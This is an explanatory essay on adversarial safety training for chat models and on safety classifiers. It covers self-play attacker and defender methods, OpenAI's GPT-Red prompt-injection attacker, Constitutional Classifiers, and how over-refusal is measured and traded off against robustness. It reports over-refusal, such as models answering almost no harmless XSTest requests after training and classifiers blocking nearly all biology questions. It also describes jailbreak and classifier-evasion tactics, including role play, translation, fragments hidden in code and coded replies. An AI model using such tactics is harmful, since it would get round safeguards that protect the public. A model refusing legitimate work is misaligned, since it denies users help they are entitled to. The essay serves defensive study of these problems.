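A photograph keeps its label when its colours shift slightly, so an image classifier can train on the altered photograph with the original label. Nobody can list the acceptable replies to every prompt for a chat model, so a judge scores each reply instead. The judge's mistakes do more damage than a few wrong labels would, because the attacker and the defender both train on its scores. The attacker may find prompts whose harmless answers the judge scores as harmful, and the defender may learn to give harmful answers that the judge scores as safe.

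Developers block the loopholes they notice. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) rejects attacks that already contain the forbidden material and only ask for it in another form, such as a translation, because the reply tells the user nothing new. It also rejects prompts that do not resemble a plausible conversation. Bullwinkel and colleagues give the defender no reward if more than 30% of the letters in its reply to an English request are non-Latin, because switching languages is an easy way to evade the judge.

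### Searching over text

In 2024 Mazeika and colleagues published *HarmBench*, a collection of harmful requests for testing models, together with a training method called R2D2. It runs the GCG attack inside the training loop. Running GCG from scratch for every prompt at every step would take far too long, so R2D2 keeps a pool of 180 attack prompts and repeats these steps:

1. Draw a few prompts from the pool and improve each with five GCG steps against the current model.
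2. Train the model to make the harmful reply that GCG aims for less likely and a refusal more likely.
3. Train on ordinary conversations at the same time, to keep the model useful.
4. Every so often, replace part of the pool with new prompts.

R2D2 keeps its attacks and goes on improving them, whereas PGD training discards its attacks and RAD keeps them all. It needs no judge, because GCG targets a particular opening to the reply and the loss measures how likely the model is to produce that opening. The resulting model resisted GCG well but was much less resistant to prompts that another language model had reworded in ordinary prose. R2D2 is now mainly of historical interest, partly because searching over text is slow. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, point out that an early method of this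 kind sometimes needed hours for a single attack.

### Perturbing embeddings and activations

A language model converts each token into a list of numbers, its *embedding*, and then transforms these numbers layer by layer. The intermediate results are its *activations*. Both can change gradually, so the defender can go back to gradient steps and a small permitted set. Let $h_\theta(x)$ be the activations at some layer and $g_\theta$ the rest of the network. The objective is then

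$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon} L\big(g_\theta(h_\theta(x)+\delta),\,y\big)\Big],$$

where $y$ is the text of a refusal. The inner step looks for the small change $\delta$ that makes the model most inclined to comply, and the outer step trains the model to refuse in spite of it. In 2024 Xhonneux and colleagues applied this to embeddings, under the name of continuous adversarial training. Sheshadri and colleagues applied it to activations in several layers, which they called latent adversarial training. Both methods needed far less computation than R2D2.

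Perturbing activations restores the mathematics of the image case but uses a different attacker. Most perturbed activations don't correspond to any possible prompt, and a long role-play prompt may move the activations much further than $\varepsilon$. The defender hopes that a model that refuses under arbitrary shifts in its activations will also refuse under the shifts that real prompts cause.

Liu and colleagues tested latent adversarial training on two open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. The training almost eliminated harmful replies, but the models also answered fewer harmless requests. On XSTest, a test of harmless requests that sound dangerous, the share they answered fell from 92.4% to 0.4% for Llama and from 94.8% to 55.2% for Qwen. Mądry and colleagues' smallest networks had failed similarly by assigning every digit to one class. The large difference between the models suggests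 that the outcome depends heavily on the settings, and Liu and colleagues were testing a competitor to their own method.

### Training a second model to attack

Most recent work uses a language model to write the attacks. The attacker model $\rho_\phi$, with parameters $\phi$, receives a harmful request and rewrites it, the defender model replies, and a judge scores the reply. The problem is then

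$$\min_\theta\ \max_\phi\ \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim\rho_\phi(\cdot\mid x)}\,\mathbb{E}_{r\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x')}\,J(x,r).$$

A trained attacker, unlike PGD, applies what worked on one request to the next, but it must use the same parameters for every request. The attacks it finds may still be far less harmful than the worst case, as with PGD, so a low loss does not prove that the model is safe.

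Gradients can't pass through sampled text, so both models learn by *reinforcement learning*, which makes outputs with high rewards more likely. In a widely used version called GRPO, the attacker writes a group of rewordings, and each counts as good or bad relative to the others:

$$\text{advantage}_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}.$$

If two of eight rewordings succeed, with a reward of 1, and the others get 0, the successful ones have an advantage of 1.73 and the others −0.58. If all eight fail, every advantage is 0 and the attacker learns nothing. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that the defender soon dominates when both models start untrained, because fending off weak attacks is easier than inventing strong ones. They therefore train the attacker alone first. Removing a model's tendency to refuse was no substitute for training it to attack. A version of Llama without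 refusals succeeded with 14% of requests against GPT-4.1, compared with 72.5% for a similar-sized Qwen model trained as an attacker.

### One model in both roles

In Self-RedTeam, the method of Liu and colleagues, a single model plays both attacker and defender. The attacker rewrites a harmful or legitimate request, and the defender replies to the rewritten version. In each role, the model first writes out reasoning that the other role does not see. A judge model labels whether the prompt is harmful, whether the reply is harmful and whether the reply is a refusal. If each part of the reward is worth 1, the total rewards are as follows.

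| Prompt and reply | Defender | Attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompt, refusal | 2 | −2 |
| Harmful prompt, safe reply that is not a refusal | 0 | 0 |
| Harmful prompt, harmful reply | −2 | 2 |
| Legitimate prompt, safe answer | 2 | −2 |
| Legitimate prompt, refusal | 0 | 0 |

The game is zero-sum apart from a small reward to the attacker for keeping the original intent and a small reward to both roles for using the right format. A false alarm, meaning the refusal of a legitimate prompt, lowers the defender's reward by 2 compared with answering, and a harmful reply lowers it by 4 compared with refusing. In Dalvi and colleagues' tests, by contrast, false alarms always carried the larger penalty.

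Liu and colleagues prove that at a Nash equilibrium, the defender's reply to any prompt is safe according to the judge. They assume that a refusal always earns zero, so the defender can guarantee at least zero by always refusing. No prompt can therefore get a negative reward at equilibrium, because the attacker would switch to it and push the defender's reward below zero. In the actual training, however, refusing a harmful prompt earns the top reward, and nothing guarantees that training reaches an equilibrium.

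Wen, He and colleagues (2026), in *MAGIC*, point out that this guarantee covers only the average reply. Suppose the attacker never uses a certain prompt, and the defender would answer it well 60% of the time, for a reward of 1, and harmfully 40% of the time, for a reward of −1. The average reward is 0.2, which satisfies the theorem. Wen and colleagues use a stricter equilibrium, in which the defender must respond optimally to every possible prompt, including those the attacker never sends. Every reply it might give is then at least as good as a refusal, which rules out the harmful 40%.

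Liu and colleagues trained on 26,000 requests, half of them harmful. For Qwen2.5-7B, attack success fell from 86.4% to 48.9% on WildJailbreak, a collection of disguised harmful requests, and from 30.5% to 18.5% under the PAIR attack. A multi-turn attack still succeeded 80% of the time, down from 88%.

Keeping the model useful required additional training. Training with the game alone lowered the win rate of the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 on AlpacaEval 2, which compares answers to everyday requests, from 36.9% to 21.0%. Adding ordinary training on the original model's own answers raised the win rate to 38.1%, but it also raised attack success on WildJailbreak from 27.2% to 37.2%, so some of the safety had come at the expense of usefulness.

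### Separate models and separate goals

Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, object to both features of this design. They argue that a single model that can write harmful attacks when prompted to is necessarily unsafe as a defender. They also think a zero-sum reward makes the attacker's task too easy. In their method, AdvGame, the defender should comply with legitimate requests and deflect harmful ones by offering safe information on a related topic. If the attacker's reward were the negative of the defender's, the attacker could win by getting the defender to produce gibberish, which is neither compliance nor deflection.

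Paulus and colleagues therefore give the attacker its own goal. It is rewarded for getting the model to comply with a harmful request or deflect a legitimate one, and gibberish earns no reward. Brückner and Scheffer had made the same objection to worst-case spam filters.

The objection applies less clearly to Self-RedTeam. Its judge would presumably label gibberish as harmless and not a refusal, which gives the attacker less reward than a harmful reply does. On a legitimate prompt, however, the same labels would give the defender the maximum reward for gibberish, so the defender could exploit the loophole there.

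AdvGame also replaces scores with comparisons, because language models are better at choosing between two replies than at giving consistent marks. In each round:

1. The attacker rewrites a request in two ways.
2. The defender writes two replies to each version.
3. The judge picks the better reply for the defender and the better rewording for the attacker. A rewording that changes the meaning of the request always loses to one that keeps it.
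4. Both models shift probability from the losing text to the winning one.

For the defender, the loss on a winning reply $r_w$ and a losing reply $r_l$ is

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(r_w\mid x')\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(r_l\mid x')}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(r_w\mid x')\,\pi_\theta(r_l\mid x')}\right),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before training and $\beta$ is 0.1. If the model has doubled the probability of the winner and halved that of the loser, the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.63. The comparison with $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ keeps both models close to where they started, and so keeps the attacker writing readable text.

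Each model's training step treats the other model's current behaviour as fixed. Because their objectives differ, Danskin's theorem does not justify this shortcut here, and the training searches for a Nash equilibrium instead of the Stackelberg solution.

Paulus and colleagues argue that the equilibrium is unique if the defender can choose its reply to each prompt independently, because its best reply then does not depend on how often the attacker sends that prompt. This holds only if a prompt's wording determines whether the request is harmful. If the same words could come from a criminal or a student, the best reply depends on how often each sends them. Dalvi and colleagues made this calculation for spam. In real models, the replies are not independent either, because training on one prompt changes the replies to others. It therefore matters which attacks the defender trains on.

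Wen and colleagues also use two models but keep the game zero-sum, apart from a reward to the attacker for correct format. They first train the attacker on examples of 20 disguising strategies, with the reasoning behind each written out by another language model. They then train the two models in turn, freezing one while the other learns. During this training, the attacker began to combine strategies, for example a role play with a translation into French.

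The table compares the three methods on Qwen2.5-7B. Attack success, measured before and after training, is the percentage of disguised harmful prompts that got a harmful reply.

| | Self-RedTeam | AdvGame | MAGIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | One shared model | Two models | Two models |
| Updates | Both roles together | Both models together | In turn |
| Game | Zero-sum, plus small extra rewards | Separate goals | Zero-sum, plus a format reward |
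| Judge's output | Labels | Choice between two texts | Labels |
| Attack success, WildJailbreak | 86.4 → 48.9 | 69.6 → 8.5 | 70.1 → 19.8 |
| Attack success, HarmBench | 27.8 → 16.1 | 31.6 → 4.7 | 36.3 → 5.5 |
| Legitimate WildJailbreak prompts answered | 99.2 → 97.9 | 100 → 94.4 | 99.2 → 96.8 |
| Win rate, AlpacaEval 2 | 33.4 → 34.9 | 29.9 → 27.6 | 33.7 → 33.2 |

The starting figures for the same model differ mainly because each group used a different judge. On WildJailbreak, the untrained model looks 17 percentage points safer in one column than in another, so only comparisons within one group's tests are reliable. On that benchmark, Paulus and colleagues measured 41.1% for Self-RedTeam and 8.5% for AdvGame, while Wen and colleagues measured 44.2% for Self-RedTeam and 19.8% for MAGIC. The newer methods, AdvGame and MAGIC, therefore both improve on Self-RedTeam, but the figures don't show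 which is better.

The measured improvement also depends on the judge. Wen and colleagues report that, on undisguised HarmBench requests, MAGIC reduced harmful replies from 25.0% to 1.9% when the judge was the model that had supplied the training rewards, and from 25.6% to 13.4% when it was GPT-4o. The defender may have learned to satisfy its training judge, although Self-RedTeam, which trained with a different judge, shows a similar gap, with 4.7% harmful replies under the first judge and 19.4% under GPT-4o. Safety classifiers may share blind spots, or the two tests may have differed in other ways.

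Other models lost more of their usefulness. After AdvGame training, Llama-3.1-8B answered 69.9% of legitimate WildJailbreak prompts, down from 98.8%. MAGIC lowered the AlpacaEval win rate of the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model from 38.1% to 31.0%, which seems inconsistent with Wen and colleagues' statement that their method does not compromise helpfulness.

The set of permitted attacks matters here, as it did for images. AdvGame trains the model against an attacker that writes readable prose. On Qwen, this training reduced the success rate of PAIR, whose attacks are also readable, from 45.0% to 7.2%. The success rate of GCG, which adds often unreadable text to the end of a prompt, fell only from 61.6% to 25.3%, slightly worse than Self-RedTeam's 23.4%. Paulus and colleagues deliberately left such attacks to a separate filter.

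### How much does a learning attacker add?

All three groups compared their full method with a version in which the attacker did not learn. The results disagree.

Liu and colleagues trained the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on a fixed set of attacks. The defender soon did almost perfectly on its training prompts, but attacks from WildJailbreak succeeded 51.4% of the time, compared with 27.2% after self-play. With ordinary training added to both, the rates were 50.5% for fixed attacks and 37.2% for self-play. Self-play took 44% to 48% longer because it generated about 50% more training examples, and the extra examples may explain part of the difference in attack success.

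Freezing the attacker made less difference in Paulus and colleagues' experiments, where attack success on WildJailbreak was 16.6% with a frozen attacker and 8.5% with a learning one. Two other changes raised attack success more. It rose to 30.8% when the judge scored replies one at a time instead of comparing them, even though the rewards during training looked better, and to 49.5% when the training texts came from the latest version of each model instead of a running average of recent versions.

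In Wen and colleagues' tests, the defender trained against a frozen attacker was safer than the one trained with the full method, but less useful. WildJailbreak attacks succeeded against it 12.7% of the time, compared with 19.8% for the full method. It answered 91.6% of legitimate WildJailbreak prompts versus 96.8%, and its AlpacaEval win rate was 23.5% versus 33.2%.

One explanation is that Liu and colleagues' comparison kept the prompts fixed, whereas a frozen attacker model still writes new rewordings throughout training, and that variety may provide much of the benefit. The attacker's strength also seems to matter. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen defender against attackers of two sizes, and training against the larger one reduced attack success on WildJailbreak to 21.2%, compared with 31.7% for the smaller. The share of legitimate prompts answered fell as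 well, from 95.6% to 88.8%.

An attacker that learns can also come to rely on a single tactic. When Liu and colleagues trained an attacker against a frozen defender, 86.3% of its attacks used the same tactic. With self-play, no tactic accounted for more than 30%. But Bullwinkel and colleagues saw the range of attacks shrink even though both models were learning, and two methods meant to preserve variety did not solve the problem. For images, Mądry and colleagues showed that the many local maxima PGD found had similar loss. Nobody has comparable evidence for text, so a defender that has learned to resist its attacker's most common tactic may remain vulnerable to a much more damaging one.

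### Training at OpenAI

According to Wallace and colleagues, developers commonly reward models for resisting attacks written by human testers or other models, or taken from real use. They cite documents from OpenAI and Anthropic as examples. They add that models overfit to these attacks because the collections are limited in size.

OpenAI built an attacker model, GPT-Red, from GPT-5.5 and uses it only internally. Training it took about as much computation as OpenAI uses for the reinforcement learning of a main model. GPT-Red can send test attacks to the defender, read the responses and revise its attack before submitting a final version. An attack that breaks the rules of the scenario gets no reward. In early runs against a single defender, GPT-Red often ended up with a narrow range of attacks, so OpenAI now trains it against many defenders at once.

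Most of this training concerns *prompt injections*, instructions hidden in a web page, email or file that a model reads while working for somebody else. The model should ignore the injected instruction and finish the job, so the defender can't win by refusing. The attacker's reward usually depends on whether the injection works, while the defender's depends on both resisting the injection and completing the original task.

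For jailbreaks, OpenAI uses an objective much closer to the min-max formula. A judge scores how near the reply is to the most harmful possible answer, the attacker maximises this score, and the defender minimises it by refusing or giving a safe answer. But Wallace and colleagues say GPT-Red has had less training on jailbreaks, and their main results are for prompt injections.

OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (July 2026) announced that the company had used the finished attacker to generate prompt injections for training GPT-5.6. OpenAI had already used weaker attackers to train several earlier models. GPT-Red had learned to attack models up to GPT-5.5, so unless it also adapted to GPT-5.6 during that model's training, GPT-5.6 trained on the best responses to earlier models. OpenAI's approach would then resemble that of Dalvi and colleagues, whose new filter anticipated edits aimed at the old one, although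 OpenAI repeats the cycle with each model.

GPT-5.6 failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections, which are placed in the user's own messages. GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2% of attacks that imitate the model's own reasoning, and GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9%. OpenAI also reports that general abilities were unaffected and that the model did not start refusing legitimate requests. In harder tests, which used GPT-Red's strongest attacks and entire types of task that OpenAI had kept out of training, GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of the injections.

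## The cost to legitimate messages

A developer can make a chat model safer by having it refuse more requests, and a mail provider can catch more spam by blocking more mail, but both then turn away more legitimate messages. The 2004 spam filter included an explicit numerical penalty for blocking legitimate mail. Min-max training has no such penalty, so developers of chat models have had to find other ways to decide how many legitimate requests they are willing to block.

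### Four payoffs and one threshold

Dalvi and colleagues set the penalty for a false alarm, $\lambda$, at 10, 100 or 1,000 because they considered a single missed spam fairly insignificant and a lost legitimate message "potentially disastrous". With their other payoffs, the filter should block a message that is spam with probability $p$ when

$$\frac{p}{1-p}>\frac{1+\lambda}{2}.$$

| Penalty for a false alarm | Odds needed to block | Probability of spam | Log-odds |
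|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.5 | 84.6% | 1.7 |
| 100 | 50.5 | 98.1% | 3.9 |
| 1,000 | 500.5 | 99.8% | 6.2 |

The odds are only about half of $\lambda$ because each correct decision gains 1. A false alarm replaces that gain with a loss of $\lambda$, a difference of $1+\lambda$, while a missed spam message replaces it with a loss of 1, a difference of 2.

A high penalty for false alarms also helps spammers. Increasing it from 10 to 1,000 raises the threshold by 4.5, a larger shift than the four innocent words in the earlier example could produce together. Under the lowest penalty, a spammer has to edit a message with log-odds of 5 to get it past the filter, but under the highest it gets through unedited.

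Naive Bayes also tends to give probabilities that are too extreme, because it treats related words as independent evidence. A message that it rates 99.8% likely to be spam may well be legitimate. This may be why the plain filter still blocked one linguist's message at the highest penalty.

### When almost all traffic is innocent

The filter's odds depend on both the words in a message and the *base rate*, the overall share of spam. Spam made up 16.6% of Ling-Spam, so the odds that a message was spam were about 1 to 5 before the filter examined its words. To reach odds of 5.5 to 1, a message had to be about 28 times as probable among spam as among legitimate mail. If only one message in 10,000 were spam, a message would have to be about 55,000 times as probable among spam to reach the same odds.

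Dalvi and colleagues encountered this dependence when they trained on Ling-Spam and tested on their second collection, in which more than half the messages were spam. They left the base rate out of the calculation for that test because the rate from Ling-Spam would have been wrong.

Suppose a filter catches 95% of bad messages and wrongly blocks 0.4% of good ones. The table shows what happens to a million messages under two base rates. The lower rate is made up, but the share of people who ask a chatbot for help with a weapon is presumably also tiny.

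| | 16.6% bad | 0.01% bad |
|---|---|---|
| Bad messages blocked | 157,700 | 95 |
| Good messages blocked | 3,336 | 4,000 |
| Share of blocked messages that are bad | 98% | 2.3% |

At the lower base rate, the filter blocks about 42 good messages for every bad one, even though its error rates are the same. It is worth using only if missing a bad message does at least 42 times as much harm as blocking a good one. The 2004 penalties treated blocking a good message as worse than missing a bad one, so a defender who used them here would switch the filter off.

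### What min-max training gives up

The min-max objective averages the loss on the worst permitted version of each input. It has no separate term for unaltered inputs or for false alarms. It still protects accuracy on unaltered inputs to some extent, because the unaltered input is in the permitted set and so its loss can't exceed the worst-case loss. That protection is weak when the defender can't make the worst-case loss small.

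Suppose network A is right on 95% of ordinary images and 44% of attacked ones, and network B on 85% and 45%. A defender who counts only worst-case errors chooses B, and gives up ten points of accuracy on ordinary images to gain one point on attacked ones. If fewer than about 91% of inputs come from an attacker, A makes fewer errors overall. Adversarial training reduced the ordinary accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' wide CIFAR-10 network by about eight points.

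Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) argued in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* that such a loss can be unavoidable. In their example, each input belongs to class $+1$ or $-1$ and has one strong feature, which equals the class with probability $q$ and its opposite otherwise. It also has many weak features, each of which is noise that leans very slightly towards the class.

Let $q$ be 95%, and let there be 10,000 weak features, each with a mean of 0.03 times the class and a standard deviation of 1. A single weak feature predicts the class 51% of the time, but the average of all of them predicts it 99.9% of the time. An attacker who can shift every feature by 0.06 can change each weak feature's mean to −0.03 times the class, and a classifier that averages the weak features is then wrong 99.9% of the time. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is right 95% of the time with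 or without the attack.

Tsipras and colleagues proved that no classifier can have both advantages. If its ordinary accuracy is at least $1-\delta$, its accuracy under this attack is at most

$$\frac{q}{1-q}\,\delta .$$

With $q=0.95$, a classifier with 99% ordinary accuracy can be right on at most 19% of attacked inputs. The attack makes a typical input look exactly like one of the rare natural inputs whose strong feature is wrong, so a classifier that gets those rare inputs right must misclassify the attacked ones. More training data would not help, because the conflict is a property of the data distribution.

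Real photographs may not have this structure. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy Versus Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured the distance between CIFAR-10 images of different classes. Even the closest pair differed in some colour value by almost seven times the usual attack limit. A classifier could therefore, in principle, be both accurate and robust on these images, so much of the observed loss of accuracy must come from how networks learn.

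Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2019) gave defenders a way to choose their position on the trade-off in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*. Laurent El Ghaoui, who had trained classifiers against boxes around the data in 2003, was one of them. Their method, TRADES, minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[L\big(f(x),y\big)+\beta\max_{x'\in S(x)}L\big(f(x),f(x')\big)\Big].$$

The first term penalises wrong answers on unaltered images, and the second penalises answers that change when the attacker alters the image. Raising $\beta$ from 1 to 6 lowered a CIFAR-10 network's accuracy on unaltered images from 88.6% to 84.9% and raised its accuracy under 20-step PGD from 49.1% to 56.6%.

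Larger networks and more data have since improved accuracy on both unaltered and attacked images. Under AutoAttack, the $\beta=6$ network scores 53.1%. In *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) added 500,000 unlabelled photographs to the training data and reached 89.7% on unaltered images and 59.5% under AutoAttack. In 2024, a network by Bartoldson and colleagues reached 93.7% and 73.7%. Its accuracy on unaltered images is still below that of the best ordinary classifiers, which score above 99% on CIFAR-10.

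The setting $\beta$ weighs mistakes on ordinary images against instability under attack. It gives a cat mistaken for a dog the same weight as a dog mistaken for a cat, so it can't penalize false alarms separately. A spam filter or a chat model also needs one weight for blocking legitimate messages and another for letting harmful ones through.

### Measuring over-refusal

In chat models, a false alarm is an *over-refusal*, the refusal of a legitimate request. Researchers measure over-refusal with test sets such as XSTest and OR-Bench, which consist of harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a process on a computer. Developers also count refusals in ordinary conversations, either from their own customers or from public collections such as WildChat.

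Refusal rates can differ greatly between a test set and ordinary use. A model might refuse 5% of a test set of borderline requests but almost nothing in ordinary use, where such requests are rare. The test set is better for comparing models, while the rate in ordinary use is closer to what users experience. An average over all traffic can still hide a group, such as chemistry students, whose requests the model refuses often.

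Recent models rarely over-refuse on general safety tests. Anthropic reports that its Claude Opus 5 has one of the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model and still responds harmlessly to most single harmful requests. The trade-off persists in narrower fields. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious cybersecurity requests in a coding tool much more reliably than its predecessor but also refused more legitimate ones.

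Such figures measure the model's own behaviour, but many providers now put a separate filter around the model. According to Anthropic, the models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 had very low over-refusal on its general safety tests. At launch, however, a separate classifier blocked almost all biology questions from Fable 5's users.

### A filter around the model

A *safety classifier* is the closest modern equivalent of the spam filter. It scores the conversation, and the provider blocks the exchange if the score passes a threshold. The provider can change this threshold immediately, whereas changing how readily a chat model refuses usually requires more training or new instructions. The classifier can also score the reply, which is useful because a jailbreaker may disguise the request but still needs a usable answer.

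In Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, researchers at Anthropic described a pair of such filters, one for requests and one for replies. They started from a "constitution", a list in plain language of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. Explaining school chemistry is permitted, for example, and helping someone acquire restricted chemicals is forbidden. They then produced the training data in four steps:

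1. A language model without safety training wrote requests in each category, together with harmful and harmless replies.
2. Other programs translated and paraphrased these texts and wrapped them in known jailbreaks.
3. A language model read descriptions of known attack techniques and wrote new attacks, including some that unfold over several turns.
4. The researchers added a large pool of harmless conversations to keep false alarms down.

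This is training on attacks without the inner maximisation of min-max training. The attacking model worked from descriptions of known techniques and was not trained to find the current classifier's weaknesses.

The reply classifier updates its score after every token and stops the reply as soon as the score is too high. A long harmless answer therefore has many chances to be stopped by mistake. If each token had an independent one-in-100,000 chance of causing a false alarm, a 1,000-token answer would have about a 1% chance of being stopped.

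Sharma and colleagues first tested a prototype against human attackers. They invited 405 participants, about 183 of whom took an active part, and offered up to $15,000 for a *universal jailbreak*, a single strategy that works on nearly all questions in a field. The targets were ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In an estimated 3,000 hours or more, nobody submitted a strategy that answered all ten questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. The most successful participants mostly exploited the grading, either by rewording questions until they were nearly harmless or by getting very long answers that gained points through their length.

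The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Anthropic's Claude.ai, so the result shows only that a filter can be very robust if false alarms hardly matter. The researchers then built a version that needed less computation and covered only chemical weapons, with a longer list of permitted content and new thresholds. It raised the share of blocked attacks from 14% to 95% on automated tests that used disguises not included in its training. Refusals on ordinary traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, and running the model required 23.7% more computation.

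Both results need some caution. The traffic sample contained 5,000 conversations, so the increase in refusals amounts to about 19 conversations, and the human attackers never targeted this version. When Sharma and colleagues applied the improved method to the prototype's wider range of weapons, it refused about 1.7% of traffic, so broader coverage brought more false alarms.

As with images, scale made the trade-off less severe. At a fixed false-alarm rate, larger classifiers trained on more data caught more attacks.

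### The second generation

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, set out to fix two weaknesses that further testing had revealed. Attackers scattered pieces of a harmful question through a harmless text, such as a computer program, and had the model reassemble it. They also had the model disguise its reply, for example by calling chemicals "food flavorings", so that the reply looked harmless on its own. Such tricks also make the model less accurate, and so less useful to the attacker. On a test of graduate-level science questions, two of them reduced its accuracy from 74% to 49% in one case and 32% in the other.

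The new classifier reads the reply together with the request. This makes the code much easier to spot but takes 50% more computation than the old pair. Cunningham and colleagues then saved computation by checking in two stages. In the final system, a *linear probe* (a weighted sum of the chat model's activations) scores every exchange, which adds almost no computation. Only exchanges with a suspicious score go to the larger classifier, and the final score combines the probe's score with the classifier's.

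When the second stage clears an exchange that the probe flagged, the false alarm uses only a little extra computation and the user notices nothing. In a month of traffic, the probe flagged about 5.5% of exchanges, but the whole system would have refused only 0.05%. Much of the saving comes from deciding message by message which features to measure. Dalvi and colleagues mentioned this possibility and included a penalty for measuring each feature, but did not pursue the idea.

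The probe's training also penalises false alarms heavily. Let $z_t$ be its average score over the 16 tokens up to position $t$. The loss at each position has the weight

$$w_t=\frac{e^{z_t/\tau}}{\sum_{t'}e^{z_{t'}/\tau}},$$

where $\tau$ was 1. Suppose a harmless reply has scores of −2, −2 and 3 at three positions. The last position, where the probe is confidently wrong, receives 99% of the weight. The loss is then 3.0, compared with 1.1 if all positions counted equally. In a harmful reply, the same weighting lets the probe ignore a harmless opening.

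The table compares the four systems that Cunningham and colleagues tested. A serious vulnerability is an attack that got a system to answer more than five of the eight target questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model gives.

| System | Computation for the filter (old pair = 100) | Serious vulnerabilities | Attack queries | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old pair of classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
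| Request and reply read together | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two stages, no probe | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Final system with probe | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the final system adds about 1% to the computation needed to run Claude Opus 4. This is a large improvement, since Xu and colleagues list heavy computation among the main drawbacks of existing defences.

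The fall in false alarms is less certain. Anthropic reports an 87% drop, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but the 0.38% comes from the 2025 system on different traffic. The old pair in the table refused 0.073%, so the comparable drop is about a third. Two of the intermediate systems refused less than the final one. Some of the refused exchanges may have been harmful, so the true rate of false alarms could be lower.

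The newer designs as a group are more robust, with 8 serious vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, less than half the old rate. The final system alone had one in 198,000 queries, which is too little evidence of an improvement, because even at the old rate there would have been about a 12% chance of finding one or none. Nobody found a universal jailbreak for the final system in about 1,700 hours. Nobody found one in the bounty programme for the two-stage system without the probe either, but experts outside the programme did, with much effort and automated tools.

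### Caps and safety margins instead of prices

None of these systems has a published payoff table. Sharma and colleagues chose the thresholds that caught the most attacks while keeping false alarms within fixed limits. Refusals could rise by at most 0.5 percentage points on multi-turn WildChat conversations and at most 5 points on OR-Bench, and false alarms on single WildChat requests could not exceed 5%.

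Setting such a cap implies a judgment about how much worse it is to miss a harmful request than to block a legitimate one. Suppose a million requests include 100 harmful ones, and raising the cap from 0.05% to 0.38% of legitimate requests would increase the number of harmful ones caught from 80 to 95. The provider would block about 3,300 more legitimate requests to catch 15 more harmful ones, or 220 for each. A provider that keeps the lower cap is acting as if missing a harmful request were less than 220 times as bad as blocking a legitimate one.

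A cap on the share of legitimate requests blocked and a fixed penalty for each one blocked lead to different decisions when the base rate of harmful requests changes. If harmful requests became twice as common, any given suspicious request would be about twice as likely to be harmful, so a defender using the penalty would block on weaker evidence. A defender using the cap would keep the same threshold.

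Anthropic has described its reasoning for its most capable models in terms much closer to those used for the 2004 filter. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company deliberately launched the model with almost all biology requests blocked because misuse could be catastrophic. The classifier also blocked a "safety margin" of requests that were very likely harmless. If a missed harmful request is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the defender should block anything with more than about a 0.1% chance of being harmful. The 2004 filter with the highest penalty for false alarms required a 99.8% chance of spam to block a message.

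The harm from a false alarm also depends on what happens to the blocked message, as it did for deleted and returned mail. When Fable 5's biology classifier blocks a request, a less capable model, Opus 5, answers instead, so the user still gets a reply, but a lower-quality one. In August 2026, Anthropic reduced these substitutions by about 85% after rewriting the classifier's constitution and retraining the classifier. Requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the weaker model.

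The margin also grows with the harm a model could do. In September 2026, Anthropic chose a wider margin for Fable 5.1 because the model was better at cyberattacks, but improved safeguards still kept false alarms below Fable 5's level at launch. On Terminal-Bench, a test of ordinary command-line tasks, Fable 5.1 scores 5.1 points lower than Mythos 5.1, which has the same weights but lighter safeguards. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, the blogger paddo (2026) attributes the gap to cybersecurity safeguards that interfered with tasks unrelated to cyberattacks.

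Min-max training thus dropped the explicit numerical penalty for a false alarm. Safety classifiers brought the underlying judgement back as caps, margins and weaker substitutes, but the penalty itself is still missing. Outsiders can see how many legitimate requests a provider blocks, but without that number they can't check whether its thresholds match its own view of the harm.

Providers can also reduce false alarms by applying different safeguards to different groups of users. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one model offered under two names. Everyone can use Fable, which has the strict safeguards, while organisations in biomedicine and cybersecurity can apply for access to Mythos. Malicious requests are presumably much rarer among the organisations Anthropic approves. If one in a million of their requests were malicious, instead of one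 in 10,000, the filter in the base-rate example would block about 4,200 legitimate requests for each harmful one, instead of 42.

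## Attackers who adapt after training

During training, the defender simulates an attacker and changes the model to resist the attacks it finds. A real attacker arrives after training and can study the model for as long as they like, and the model stays the same until the defender replaces it. A model that resists the simulated attacker may therefore still fail against the real one.

### A filter and a spammer that never settle

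The main tests of Dalvi and colleagues ended after one move by each side, but they also let the contest on Ling-Spam run for more than ten rounds, with a spammer who could add words. Every round had four steps:

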